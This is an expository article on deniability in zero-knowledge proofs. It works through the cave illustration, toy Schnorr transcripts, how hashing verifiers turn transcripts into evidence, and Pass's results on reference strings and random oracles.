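# Deniability and Non-Transferability of Zero-Knowledge Transcripts

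## What a zero-knowledge transcript is and why it can be forged

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A customer can use such a proof to show that she is an adult without disclosing her date of birth, and the holder of a smart card can show that the card contains a certain secret key without the key leaving the card. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defined the idea, and cryptographers have since applied it to identification, electronic voting and digital money.

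A written proof of a theorem is transferable, which means that anyone who holds it can copy it and the copy will convince a later reader as well as the original convinced the first. Zero-knowledge proofs that take the form of a live exchange are usually not transferable. The verifier is convinced and keeps the transcript, which is the full record of the messages in one run, but cannot use it to convince a third party (anyone other than the prover and the verifier), because the verifier could have written the whole transcript without the prover. Such a protocol is called deniable, because the prover can later say that no exchange took place and the transcript is no evidence that one did. Neither property is better in general, and ZKProof, a community that publishes a reference handbook on these proofs, advises designers to determine which one their application needs.

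### Proof by questioning

In the older model of an efficient proof, the prover writes down a string and the verifier checks it. In Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's model, both parties may toss coins and exchange messages. In return, the verifier tolerates a small chance of error, which it can reduce by repeating the procedure.

Many such protocols have three moves. The prover first sends a commitment, a value that ties the prover to a hidden random choice. After receiving it, the verifier picks a challenge at random and sends it to the prover. The prover then sends a response, and the verifier accepts or rejects based on a fixed check of the three values.

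Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement should pass. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with a small, stated probability, whatever strategy the prover uses. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that, for soundness, the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover, only the randomness of its own coin tosses. A third party who reads the transcript later has tossed no coins, and so has nothing comparable to trust.

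Zero knowledge protects the prover by ensuring that the verifier could have produced the conversation alone, and so learned nothing from it. A protocol is zero-knowledge if there is a simulator, an efficient algorithm that lacks the prover's secret but still produces transcripts indistinguishable from real ones. Goldwasser and colleagues explain "indistinguishable" by imagining a judge who receives a real or simulated sample and announces which it is. Real and simulated transcripts are indistinguishable if the judge's verdict has essentially no correlation with the sample's source. In the strictest version, both kinds of transcript occur with exactly the same probabilities, so even a judge with unlimited time and samples does no better than chance. The loosest version requires only that judges with limited computing time fail to tell them apart.

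The simulator must reproduce the verifier's whole view, which includes the verifier's private coin tosses as well as the messages. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example where this matters. The verifier picks a secret number, squares it modulo a composite number n (keeping only the remainder after dividing by n) and sends the result. The prover sends back a random square root of it. Anyone could forge these two messages by picking the root first and squaring it. But suppose n = 21 and the verifier squared 2, sent 4 and received 5, which is also a square root of 4 because 25 leaves remainder 4. The verifier adds its own 2 to the 5 and gets 7, a factor of 21. With a large n, the verifier would hold a factor that it could not have found alone, and it could show that factor to anybody as evidence, even though the messages themselves can be forged.

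### The cave

*How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*, by Quisquater, Guillou and Berson, gives the standard illustration. The entrance passage of a cave forks into left and right branches that both seem to be dead ends. A hidden door connects the two ends and opens to anyone who speaks the magic words. Mick Ali wants to prove he knows the words without revealing them. He goes in alone and walks down one branch. A television reporter then follows with a camera as far as the fork, flips a coin, and calls out the side on which Mick must appear. Mick comes out on that side, going through the door if he went down the other branch.

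Mick's choice of branch is the commitment, the coin flip is the challenge, and his appearance at the fork is the response. Someone who didn't know the words would be on the correct side half the time. Mick and the reporter play the scene forty times and Mick succeeds every time, which an impostor would do about once in a trillion attempts.

A jealous reporter from another network wants the same story. Mick has promised exclusive rights to the first network and refuses to take part, but he hints that someone could film the story without knowing the secret. The reporter hires an actor who looks like Mick. The actor cannot open the door, so about half the scenes go wrong. The reporter cuts those and keeps filming until he has forty good ones, which should take about eighty attempts. Both networks broadcast on the same evening. The dispute goes to court, and neither the judges nor the experts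 can tell the tapes apart.

The fake tape conveys no knowledge of the magic words, since nobody who made it knew them. The genuine tape is indistinguishable from the fake, so it conveys none either. This is the whole simulator argument. It follows that the first reporter cannot use his tape to convince the court, even though he was convinced himself. He knows that he flipped the coin on the spot and threw no scenes away, but the court can't learn either fact from the tape.

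Filming many caves at once makes the tape harder to fake by editing, but it can still be forged. Other researchers in the story imagine a building with a cave on every floor and film all the floors at once. With forty floors, the jealous reporter would need about a trillion takes before every double happened to stand on the correct side. He can instead agree with the doubles beforehand on the list of forty lefts and rights, then pretend to make them up during filming. Quisquater and colleagues call this simulation by prior agreement, and it works for any number of caves, or for one cave with an enormous number of passages. SFU's lecture slides, *Privacy-Preserving Cryptography*, describe a digital counterpart in which a verifier who generates its coins with a program gives the prover the program's starting value, so the prover knows every "random" question in advance.

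### Schnorr's identification protocol

The same two tricks, discarding bad takes and agreeing in advance, also work on real protocols. The simplest to work through by hand is Schnorr's protocol from *Efficient Identification and Signatures for Smart Cards* (1990), which he designed for cards with very little computing power. It built on an earlier protocol by Chaum, Evertse and van de Graaf.

The public parameters are a large prime p, a second prime q that divides p − 1, and a number g whose powers modulo p repeat after exactly q steps. The prover picks a secret x between 0 and q − 1 and publishes y = g^x mod p. Computing y from x is quick, but recovering x from y is the discrete logarithm problem, for which nobody knows a practical method on ordinary computers when the primes are large. (Schnorr's own key is g^(−x), which flips a sign in the equations. This version follows the convention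 in Villar (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Notes*.) The prover claims to know x. The existence of x needs no proof, since every power of g has an exponent.

A run goes as follows.

1. The prover draws a random r between 0 and q − 1 and sends the commitment a = g^r mod p.
2. The verifier draws a random challenge e and sends it.
3. The prover sends the response z = r + e·x mod q.
4. The verifier accepts if g^z = a·y^e mod p.

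An honest prover always passes, because g^(r + ex) = g^r · (g^x)^e = a·y^e. The response does not reveal x, because the random r masks it. The protocol suits smart cards because the card can compute g^r, the slow step, while idle, leaving only a short multiplication once the challenge arrives.

Let p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after eleven steps, since 2^11 = 2048 = 89·23 + 1. Let the secret be x = 7, so y = 2^7 = 128, which reduces to 13 modulo 23. The prover draws r = 5 and sends a = 2^5 = 32, which reduces to 9. The verifier sends e = 3. The prover computes 5 + 3·7 = 26 and reduces it modulo 11 to get z = 4. The verifier then checks that 2^4 = 16 matches 9·13^3 modulo 23. It does, because 13^3 reduces to 12, and 9·12 = 108 reduces to 16.

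This convinces the verifier because anyone who can answer two different challenges to the same commitment can compute x. Suppose that after sending a = 9 the prover could also answer the challenge e = 5. The correct response is 5 + 5·7 = 40, which reduces to 7 modulo 11. The two responses differ by 7 − 4 = 3 and the challenges by 5 − 3 = 2, and 3 divided by 2 modulo 11 is 7, the secret. A party without x can prepare for at most one challenge, and the verifier picks that challenge with probability 1/11 in the toy group, or 2^(−t) when challenges have t bits. In *Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards*, Schnorr (1991) proved that anyone who succeeds with more than twice that probability can be used to compute discrete logarithms. He recommended 72-bit challenges for signatures.

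### The forged run

A forger can use the same method as a cheating prover who prepares for one challenge. The forger picks the challenge e and the response z at random, then solves the verifier's equation for the commitment, a = g^z·y^(−e) mod p. This formula uses only public values. For example, with e = 3 and z = 6, g^z is 2^6 = 64, which reduces to 18 mod 23. Since y^3 reduces to 12, y^(−3) is the inverse of 12, which is 2 because 12·2 = 24 leaves remainder 1. The commitment is therefore 18·2 = 36, which reduces to 13. The transcript passes the verifier's check because 2^6 and a·y^e = 13·12 = 156 both reduce to 18.

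| | Real run | Forged run |
|---|---|---|
| First | r = 5, so a = 9 | e = 3 |
| Second | e = 3 | z = 6 |
| Last | z = 4, using x = 7 | a = 13, without x |
| Transcript (a, e, z) | (9, 3, 4) | (13, 3, 6) |
| Both sides of the check | 16 | 18 |

Nothing in the second transcript marks it as a forgery, because an honest prover who drew r = 7 would have produced the same transcript: 2^7 = 13, and 7 + 3·7 = 28 reduces to 6. Every other forgery also matches a transcript that an honest prover could have produced. This toy group has 121 passing transcripts, one for each pair of challenge and response. An honest run produces each with probability 1/121, and so does the forger's formula. This is the strictest kind of indistinguishability, and even a judge who knew x could not tell the two sources apart.

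Real and forged transcripts differ in the order in which their values were chosen. Villar observes that the prover's success is convincing only if the commitment existed before the challenge. The transcript lists a, e and z in that order, but it does not show which was chosen first. The verifier knows because it received a before drawing e. This knowledge is what convinced the verifier, and it is the only thing the transcript leaves out. Adding timestamps would not help, since a forger can write those too.

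The formula expresses simulation by prior agreement in algebra. But the forger needs the challenge e before the commitment a exists, so it can imitate only a verifier who chooses e independently of a. Cryptographers call this honest-verifier zero knowledge. The argument does not cover a verifier who computes the challenge from the commitment, for instance by hashing it. For this reason, Schnorr concedes that his scheme is not zero-knowledge in the full sense, which covers verifiers who cheat.

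The jealous reporter's other method, throwing away bad takes, does work against cheating verifiers when the challenges are short. The simulator guesses the challenge, prepares a matching commitment and gives it to the verifier's program. If the program sends a different challenge, the simulator restarts it from an earlier point and tries again. This is called rewinding, and a live prover cannot do it to a live verifier. It takes two attempts on average with a one-bit challenge, but about 2^72 with Schnorr's 72-bit challenge, which is infeasible.

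### What follows for a third party

Suppose the verifier takes (9, 3, 4) to a judge and says that the owner of the key y = 13 produced it. The judge knows that the verifier could have quickly made an equally good transcript, so seeing this one should not change how likely the judge thinks the claim is. *Notions of Deniable Message Authentication* also bases its definitions of deniability on whether a simulator can produce transcripts that a judge cannot distinguish from those of a real interaction.

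According to ZKProof, the verifier cannot transfer to others the confidence it has gained. This is correct if it means transfer through the transcript, but no theorem establishes that nobody will believe the verifier. People believe witnesses who have no documents, and the verifier is a witness. Leiken and Park (2025), in *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, stress that courts have always worked with evidence that someone could have forged, and that the possibility of forgery does not show that forgery happened. *Cryptographic Deniability* states that designers of deniable messaging assume nobody will trust a leaked message without a signature, which is a prediction about how people will behave. The cave story ends with the narrator reporting that Mick Ali's television appearance has convinced many viewers, including the narrator.

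The argument also covers only a judge who reads the transcript afterwards, a setting called off-line deniability. On-line deniability, which is harder to achieve, concerns a third party who is in contact with one of the participants during the run. Vaudenay makes this distinction in *Deniable RSA Signature* and notes that ordinary zero knowledge provides only off-line deniability.

Deniability is easily confused with anonymity and deniable encryption. Anonymity hides who took part, whereas a deniable protocol may identify the prover openly. In Schnorr's protocol, for example, the card begins by sending its identification string. *The Multiple Faces of Deniability* (Ostrovsky, 2025) explains that deniable encryption lets a sender who is under pressure to reveal a message produce a different, innocent message that fits the same ciphertext. It therefore helps someone deny what they said rather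 than that they took part.

### Failed runs

A transcript is no better as evidence when a verifier wants to show that a prover took the test and failed. Forging a failure is even easier than forging a success, because it requires no algebra. Changing the last number of the real run from 4 to 5 is enough, since the check then compares 2^5 = 9 with 16 and fails. In the toy group, there are 1,331 possible triples of a power of 2, a challenge and a response, and 1,210 of them fail, so a triple chosen at random will usually fail. In the cave story, the jealous reporter finished with about forty spoiled scenes in which a man who looks like Mick Ali comes out on the wrong side. If he had broadcast those, they would have seemed to expose Mick as a fraud, even though Mick was never in the cave.

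The verifier learns something from a failed run, because a prover who knows x and follows the protocol always passes. But Goldwasser and colleagues' definition requires the prover to convince the verifier of true statements, and does not require anyone to show that a false statement is false. A prover who knows x can send a wrong z on purpose, or a bad connection can garble a correct one. So even the verifier cannot conclude from a rejected run that the prover does not know x.

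The exception is when the prover adds something only it could have made, such as a signature on each message. The signatures tie the prover to the record, whether the run succeeded or failed. Without them, any prover accused of failing can reply that the accuser made up the record, even if the accusation is true.

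## How a verifier can turn its challenges into evidence

A verifier can choose its challenge so that the prover unknowingly produces a signature. In Schnorr's protocol, the verifier is supposed to draw e at random. It can instead wait for the commitment a, pick some text m, and send e = H(a, m), where H is a public hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into a short, random-looking number. This e looks like any other challenge, so the prover answers with z = r + e·x as usual. The verifier now holds a triple that satisfies g^z = a·y^e and e = H(a, m). These are the two conditions for a valid Schnorr signature, so the transcript is a signature on m under the prover's key.

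The prover never saw m. It could be the statement "the owner of this key identified herself to me" or, if she also signs contracts with this key, a contract. If m includes the morning's headlines, the record shows that the response is no older than the headlines. The record does not prove that a conversation took place, because the owner of the key could have produced the signature alone, but she can no longer claim that the verifier made it up.

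Designers use this trick openly as the Fiat–Shamir transform. The prover hashes her own commitment to get the challenge, so she needs no verifier, and the result is a signature or a proof in a single message. The method is still widely used, and *Digital signature schemes based on code equivalence and syndrome decoding* (2026) describes two recent signature schemes, CROSS and LESS, that rely on it. Pass points out in *On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model* that someone who receives a one-message proof can send it to someone else. A verifier who hashes its challenges applies the transform to an interactive protocol without the prover's consent.

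### Why the forger's formula stops working

In the toy group, let H(a, m) = a·m mod 11 stand in for a real hash function, and fix m = 4. In the real run the prover sent a = 9, and 9·4 = 36 reduces to 3, so the verifier sends 3 and receives z = 4 as before. The forged transcript (13, 3, 6) also passes Schnorr's check, but 13·4 = 52 reduces to 8, not 3, so a judge who recomputes the hash rejects it. The forger had to choose e before calculating a, and hashing that a gives a different e.

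Of the 121 transcripts that pass Schnorr's check, only eleven also contain the challenge that the hash produces, one for each possible commitment. The forger would therefore need about eleven attempts here, and far too many with Schnorr's 72-bit challenges. Rewinding doesn't help, because if the simulator restarts the verifier's program with the same commitment, it gets the same challenge, and with a different commitment it has to guess again.

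Any simulator for the hashing verifier would forge a signature, because it would take the public key y and produce a valid signature on m. If nobody can forge Schnorr signatures, no such simulator exists. So with long challenges, Schnorr's protocol is deniable only toward verifiers who choose their challenges without looking at the commitment.

### The price of forging forty coin flips

Short challenges are different, because a forger can guess them. Suppose the reporter at the cave stops flipping a coin and instead hashes all the footage so far, taking one bit of the result as "left" or "right". A jealous reporter can no longer agree on a list of sides in advance, since the footage determines the list. But he can still film the double's entrance, compute the bit, and refilm only that entrance if the bit is wrong. The whole tape takes him about 80 attempts, as it did with the coin, and it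 passes every check, so hashing does not turn the first reporter's tape into evidence.

In the building with a cave on every floor, a single hash of the footage of all forty entrances gives all forty bits. Changing any entrance changes the whole list of bits, so the forger again needs about a trillion takes, as he did without prior agreement.

Schnorr's protocol allows the cases in between, since a challenge can have any length. In each row of the following table, a cheating prover fools a live verifier with probability 2^(−40). The message count assumes that the prover sends each response together with the next commitment.

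| Arrangement | Messages | Attempts to forge a hashed record |
|---|---|---|
| 40 rounds of 1 bit | 81 | about 80 |
| 4 rounds of 10 bits | 9 | about 4,100 |
| 2 rounds of 20 bits | 5 | about 2.1 million |
| 1 round of 40 bits | 3 | about 1.1 trillion |

Deniability therefore requires the prover to send more messages. Even the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Forty bits are enough for a live verifier, who gives a cheat one chance, but a forger working alone can keep trying, and at a million attempts a second would finish in about two weeks. A verifier who wants a record that will convince others needs challenges nearer Schnorr's 72 bits or longer. Quantum computers would make forgery easier still. By the bounds in *The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0* (2020), an attacker who evaluates the hash q times can raise the success rate against a single round by a factor of about q²,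 so roughly a million evaluations could be enough to defeat a 40-bit challenge. An attacker facing several rounds in a row handles them one at a time, as the reporter does.

The first row describes a known danger in designing one-message proofs. Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum (2021) warn in *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* that computing the challenges of a sequentially repeated proof with a hash function is unsound, whichever function is used, because a cheating prover can in effect rewind the verifier. By the same calculation, an honest prover can deny a real proof because a dishonest one could have faked it.

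### Limits on short protocols

The table suggests that a protocol with few messages and a tiny error cannot be deniable toward a hashing verifier. In *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, Goldreich and Krawczyk proved a general version of this for black-box simulators, which may feed messages to the verifier's program, read its answers and restart it, but may not look inside. They showed that only problems in BPP, the class that an efficient randomised algorithm can decide without a prover, have three-message zero-knowledge proofs with such a simulator. The same holds for any fixed number of messages if the protocol is public-coin, meaning that the verifier sends only its coin tosses.

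The proof runs the supposed simulator for a three-message public-coin protocol against a verifier who answers each commitment with a hash of it. If the statement is true, the simulator must usually produce an accepting transcript, because the real prover would. If the statement is false, the simulator must almost always fail. Otherwise a cheating prover could run it in private, pick one of its trial commitments at random and send that to the real verifier, then feed the real challenge back into the simulator and send the resulting response. If the simulator makes at most t trials, the cheating prover picks the commitment used in the accepting transcript with probability at least 1/t, which is too often for a sound protocol. Running the simulator and checking whether it succeeds therefore decides whether the statement is true, without a prover.

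The theorem applies only when the soundness error is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other such fraction as the input length n grows. With an error of one half, three-message zero-knowledge proofs exist for every problem in NP (the problems whose solutions are easy to check), given secure commitments. The theorem also doesn't cover public-coin protocols whose number of rounds grows with the input, as in the first row of the table. It doesn't help with Schnorr's protocol either, because the statement "y has an exponent" is trivially true and the prover is showing only that it knows the exponent. The argument from unforgeable signatures covers that case instead.

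"Magic Functions", by Dwork, Naor, Reingold and Stockmeyer, connected this problem to the Fiat–Shamir transform. According to the summary in *Lower Bounds for Non-Black-Box Zero Knowledge* (Barak, Lindell and Vadhan, 2004), showing that a protocol is not zero-knowledge, at least in a weak sense, is essentially equivalent to finding hash functions that make its Fiat–Shamir version sound. To see one direction, suppose the protocol is zero-knowledge even against a hashing verifier, and no efficient algorithm can decide the problem. The simulator must then produce passing transcripts for false statements as well as true ones, since otherwise running it would decide the problem. Anyone can use those transcripts to "prove" false statements, so the hashed version is not sound. A designer who makes the hashed version sound must therefore accept that some verifier can carry evidence away from the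 live version.

Goldreich and Krawczyk's limit applies to simulators that treat the verifier's program as a black box, so a simulator that reads the program might avoid it. Barak used this gap in 2001 to build a public-coin protocol for all of NP with a fixed number of messages. It is an argument, meaning it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Because it is zero-knowledge, the Fiat–Shamir transform fails on it for every efficiently computable hash function, and a verifier who computes its challenges with a hash function gets a transcript it could have made alone. *Multi-collision Resistance* goes below the black-box limit to three messages by relying on a newer assumption about hash functions. In *Weak Zero-Knowledge via the Goldreich-Levin Theorem*, Khurana, Malavolta and Tomer say that doing this from standard assumptions remains an open problem.

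Barak and colleagues doubted that the escape extends to proofs that are sound against provers of unlimited power. They conjectured that some hash functions have outputs that stay unpredictable except for a few bits, even if an attacker picks the input after seeing the function. If such functions exist, only problems in BPP have public-coin zero-knowledge proofs with a fixed number of messages. They did not know how to construct these functions from standard assumptions.

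### The graph-colouring protocol

The best-known test case was the protocol Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson used to show that every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. The prover knows a way to colour a graph's vertices with three colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour. She shuffles the three colours at random and commits to the colour of each vertex. The verifier names an edge, and the prover opens the commitments at its two ends. The verifier sees two different random colours and learns nothing from them.

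A cheating prover whose colouring fails on one edge out of 100 escapes detection in a single run with probability 0.99, so the parties need about 2,760 repetitions to reduce the error to 2^(−40). Running them in sequence preserves zero knowledge but takes thousands of messages. For more than thirty years, researchers did not know whether running them in parallel also preserves it.

Holmgren and colleagues answered no, assuming that learning with errors is hard. Learning with errors is the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors, and much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on its hardness. They built a hash function that makes the Fiat–Shamir version sound, and the negative answer then follows from the equivalence in "Magic Functions".

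The obstacle was the number of bad challenges, those that a cheating prover could answer. With one faulty edge out of 100 and t repetitions, 99^t of the 100^t possible lists of edges are bad. Earlier hash functions could avoid only a small number of bad challenges, which was enough for some other classic protocols but not for this one. Holmgren and colleagues first hash the commitments to a short string and then expand that string into t edges with an error-correcting code. They chose a code for which few short strings expand into a bad list and an efficient algorithm can find those few, so the earlier hash functions can avoid them.

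A verifier who uses this function leaves with a record that would convince a third party that the graph is colourable, provided the third party trusts that the verifier did not choose the function to suit itself. The result also requires that the number of repetitions somewhat exceed the number of edges, and that the prover commit by encrypting the colours under a public key that both parties take from a shared random string. Oded Goldreich, commenting on *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes*, considers this far stronger evidence than any before it that the parallel protocol is not zero-knowledge, and adds that he never believed it was. The result does not rule out that a specially designed commitment scheme could keep the parallel version zero-knowledge, and he proposes that case as a challenge for future work.

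### Committing to the challenges first

The hashing attack works only if the prover commits before the verifier chooses a challenge. *How To Construct Constant-Round Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems for NP* (Goldreich and Kahan, 1996) reverses that order in a five-message version of the graph-colouring proof.

1. The prover sends the setup value for a commitment scheme that the verifier will use.
2. The verifier picks its whole list of edges at random and sends a commitment to the list.
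3. The prover shuffles the colours afresh for each repetition and commits to all the colourings.
4. The verifier opens its commitment and reveals the edges.
5. The prover checks the opening and stops if it is invalid. Otherwise she opens the colours at the ends of each edge.

The verifier can still compute its edges with a hash function, but in step 2 it has no colourings to hash, and by step 4 it is bound to its list of edges. A forger can then proceed by prior agreement again, choosing the edges first and colouring only their ends correctly.

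A simulator that faces an unknown verifier has to learn the edges before it can do this. It sends commitments to meaningless colours in step 3, waits for the verifier to reveal its list, and rewinds to the point just after step 2. Then it commits again, with two different colours at the ends of each listed edge. The verifier must open the same list as before, and the simulator can answer. If the verifier refuses to open, the simulator stops, just as the real prover would. (Goldreich and Kahan needed extra care for verifiers who open only rarely, since a naive simulator could keep retrying for too long.)

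The two commitments need opposite strengths. The verifier's must hide the edges even from a prover with unlimited computing power, who could otherwise read the list and prepare a colouring to match it. It therefore binds the verifier only if certain computations are hard, and the hardness of either factoring or discrete logarithms is enough. The protocol uses two more messages than the parallel one, while the sequential one uses thousands. Goldreich and Krawczyk note that four messages suffice for an argument. The theorem on public-coin protocols does not apply, because the verifier now keeps a secret between steps 2 and 4.

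All this protects a prover against a verifier who makes up its own challenges. Separate problems arise when the verifier takes its challenges from a live outsider, and in protocols designed to stay deniable when everyone uses the same idealised public hash function.

### When the hash fails

A hashed transcript is evidence only if nobody can choose the challenge first and then find a commitment that fits it. The simplest way to break this condition is to leave the commitment a out of the hash. If the verifier computes e = H(m), anyone can compute the same e, pick z and solve for a. When H(m) = 3, the forged transcript (13, 3, 6) is again as convincing as the real one.

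Professionals have made errors of this kind, and ZKProof keeps a history of them. One affected Bulletproofs, a system for proving that a hidden number lies within a range. The original paper's instructions for applying the Fiat–Shamir transform left the public commitment to that number out of the hash, which let dishonest provers forge proofs. An entry for 2023 records similar weaknesses in many other proof systems.

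An attack made public in 2025 is more serious because it does not depend on an implementation mistake. Theorists already had examples, including Barak's, of protocols on which the transform fails with any real hash function. But researchers had contrived all of those protocols to fail, according to *How to prove false statements*, a16z crypto's announcement of a talk by the cryptographer Ron Rothblum. The new attack applies to a protocol for proving that a program ran correctly, one of the GKR family of protocols that practical systems use. The attacker chooses a program that computes the hash function and can then prove a false claim about the program's output. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in his blog series *How to prove false statements?* that the protocol's designers had hinted that combining it with Fiat–Shamir was a bad idea, but had not shown what would go wrong.

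How much a Schnorr-type record still proves depends on what a forger can do. If a verifier can find two texts, m and m′, that give the same challenge for the same commitment, one response from the prover counts as a signature on both. The record still shows that someone with the secret key took part, but not which text the response belongs to, so the headlines in m prove nothing about the record's date. If forgers can find a text to fit any commitment and challenge, they can turn every transcript from Schnorr's formula into a valid signature, and the record no longer shows even that someone with the key took part.

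A break of that second kind also affects earlier transcripts. A ten-year-old transcript looks the same as one forged today, so it remains useful as evidence only if the judge has independent grounds to believe that it existed before the break. Otherwise, the prover regains her deniability without doing anything.

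## Proofs that rely on a shared random string or a public hash function

Cryptographers classify many one-message proofs as zero-knowledge. In 2003, Pass pointed out that a verifier can prove the statement to someone else by forwarding such a proof, even though zero knowledge should leave the verifier unable to do anything new.

Some of these proofs use a common reference string, a random string that a trusted party publishes in advance. Others use a random oracle, an idealised public hash function that returns a truly random output for each new input and the same output whenever the input recurs. The prover and verifier cannot choose the string or the oracle's answers, but the standard definitions of zero knowledge let the simulator choose them, as long as they look random.

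### What the simulator can do and the verifier cannot

The forged Schnorr transcript (13, 3, 6) failed as a signature on the text m = 4 because the toy hash of 13 and 4 is 8, not 3. A simulator in the random oracle model can avoid this by picking the challenge 3 and the response 6, computing the commitment 13, and then setting the hash of 13 and 4 to 3. Cryptographers call this programming the oracle. The transcript passes every check in the simulated world, but in the real world anyone can compute the hash and get 8.

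Reference strings allow a similar trick. In one common design, the prover shows that either her statement is true or the string came from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a longer string that looks random. Suppose seeds have 100 bits and the string has 200. The generator can output at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, so a truly random string is one of them with probability at most 2^(−100), and the proof in effect establishes the statement. The simulator picks a seed, uses the generator's output as the reference string, and proves that the string came from the generator. A real verifier can't do this, because the published string almost certainly has no seed.

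Pass concludes that the standard definitions protect the prover only in matters that do not involve the string or the oracle. This is enough for some purposes. He proves that such proofs still hide which of several possible secrets the prover used, and designers have successfully used them in encryption schemes. But a one-message proof is always evidence that someone able to prove the statement took part, because the proof system would not be sound if anyone else could have written it.

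### Pass's definitions

Pass informally defines a protocol as deniable if it is zero-knowledge and the verifier can run the simulator. The simulator's output must look like a real transcript when checked against the string or oracle that already exists.

For a reference string r, drawn uniformly at random, he compares two pairs:

(r, ⟨P(w), V\*(z)⟩(x, r)) and (r, S(x, z, r)).

Here x is a true statement, w is the prover's secret, or witness, and z is any information the verifier had beforehand. V\* is any efficient verifier, including one that cheats, and the angle brackets stand for its output after a run with the prover P. The protocol is deniable if every V\* has a simulator S, running in polynomial time on average, such that any efficient judge's advantage in telling the pairs apart is negligible in the length of x. Since the judge is given r in both cases, S has to work with the string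 it receives.

The definition for a random oracle RO has the same form:

(RO, ⟨P^RO(w), V\*^RO(z)⟩(x)) and (RO, S^RO(z, x)).

The superscripts mean that each party can query the oracle. The judge can query it too, so it would catch a simulator that had made up the hash of 13 and 4. The simulator's one remaining advantage from the older definition is that it can see the inputs the verifier's program sends to the oracle. Later papers have kept the ban on programming the oracle, including *How to Delete Without a Trace* (2024), which obtains deniability from quantum states.

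### A reference string adds little

Cryptographers introduced reference strings to do things that are hard or impossible without setup, such as proving a statement in one message. Pass showed that most of this benefit disappears when the protocol must be deniable. If the soundness error is negligible and the simulator treats the verifier as a black box, only problems in BPP, which need no prover, have any of the following:

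- a deniable proof in one message or three;
- a deniable public-coin proof with a fixed number of messages;
- a proof with a fixed number of messages that stays deniable when many runs overlap;
- a deniable proof with a fixed number of messages whose simulator always finishes within a polynomial time limit, and not merely on average;
- a deniable proof whose simulator never rewinds.

The same limits hold for protocols without any setup. The last one still holds with a shared string because a simulator that can neither choose the string nor rewind has no power that a live prover lacks. If the simulator worked for false statements, a cheating prover could use it against the real verifier. Running it therefore decides the problem, as in Goldreich and Krawczyk's proof. The same argument rules out one-message proofs, since they leave nothing to rewind.

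Pass also gives a general way to remove the string from a deniable protocol.

1. The prover commits to a random string s as long as the reference string.
2. The verifier sends a random string t of the same length.
3. The prover opens her commitment.
4. Both parties combine s and t bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and run the original protocol with the result as its reference string.

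If s = 1011 and t = 0110, the reference string is 1101. The prover fixed s before seeing t, and the verifier picked t before learning s, so neither could control the result. The only extra communication is the commitment and the two strings.

The new protocol is zero-knowledge because the old one was deniable. A deniable simulator can toss the coins honestly and work with whatever string results, whereas a simulator that needed to choose the reference string would have to cheat in the coin toss. A deniable protocol with a reference string therefore cannot be much more efficient than the best zero-knowledge protocol without one, assuming commitments that bind even a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier's only new message is a random string, so the transformation also keeps public-coin protocols public-coin, and Goldreich and Krawczyk's limit on such protocols also applies to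 deniable public-coin protocols with a reference string.

Pass left open whether simulators that read the verifier's program could do better. *Constant-Round Concurrent Zero Knowledge From P-Certificates* (Chung, Lin and Pass, 2013) describes a protocol that uses a fixed number of messages, stays zero-knowledge however many runs overlap, and has a simulator that does not choose the string. The simulator extends Barak's technique of committing to the verifier's program. Under the original technique, when runs nest inside one another, the simulator has to prove facts about its own earlier proofs, and its running time can grow exponentially. Chung, Lin and Pass avoid this by assuming that long computations have short certificates that are quick to check, so the simulator can produce a certificate once and reuse it in other runs.

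Chung and colleagues also stress that deniability requires an explicit simulator. Some cryptographic assumptions imply that a simulator exists without showing how to build one, but a prover who wants to argue that the verifier could have forged a transcript needs an algorithm the verifier could have run.

### Two messages with a random oracle

A random oracle helps more, because the simulator can still see the verifier's queries. One-message deniable proofs remain impossible outside BPP, but Pass showed that two messages are enough for every problem in NP, using a protocol that requires a one-way function.

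1. The verifier picks a random r and sends c = f(r), along with a one-message proof that it knows an input that f maps to c.
2. The prover replies with a one-message proof that either x is true or she knows such an input.

The prover uses her witness for x, and her proof does not reveal which alternative she used. She doesn't know r, and the verifier's proof does not help her find it, so an honest verifier can conclude that x is true. But the verifier does know r, and could have written the second message itself by proving the other alternative. (A related design uses the verifier's long-term secret key in place of r.)

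The simulator must find r without rewinding, even when the verifier cheats. Pass makes this possible with a simple commitment. To commit to a value v, a party picks a random number s and sends RO(v, s). Except by a lucky guess, the party can open this commitment later only if it has already sent v and s to the oracle, so anyone with a list of the party's queries can look up v.

For example, let f(r) = 2^r mod 23 and suppose the verifier picks r = 7, so that c = 13. These are the numbers from Schnorr's protocol, with the verifier now in the prover's role. The verifier prepares the Schnorr commitment 9, picks the challenges 3 and 5, and computes the responses 4 and 7. It commits to both responses through the oracle, then queries the oracle on everything prepared so far to get a bit that determines which response it opens. The prover sees only that response and learns nothing about r from it.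 The simulator finds both responses in the list of queries and can compute r from them, just as two responses to one commitment revealed the secret in Schnorr's protocol.

A verifier who could answer only one of the two possible challenges would fail half the time. Pass therefore uses 2n copies, where n is the length of r in bits, and takes a separate bit from the oracle for each. The verifier's commitment queries start with 0 and the prover's with 1, which keeps the two parties' commitments separate. Since the simulator never rewinds, the protocol also stays deniable when many runs overlap. Its main drawback is the extra communication for the copies, and Pass mentions a four-message protocol that needs less.

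A reference string cannot replace the random oracle here, because two-message deniable arguments with black-box simulators do not exist in the reference string model for problems outside BPP. Pass concludes that no general method can turn every protocol that uses a random oracle into one that achieves the same task with a reference string. Researchers had previously shown this only for methods that replace the oracle with a hash function selected by the string.

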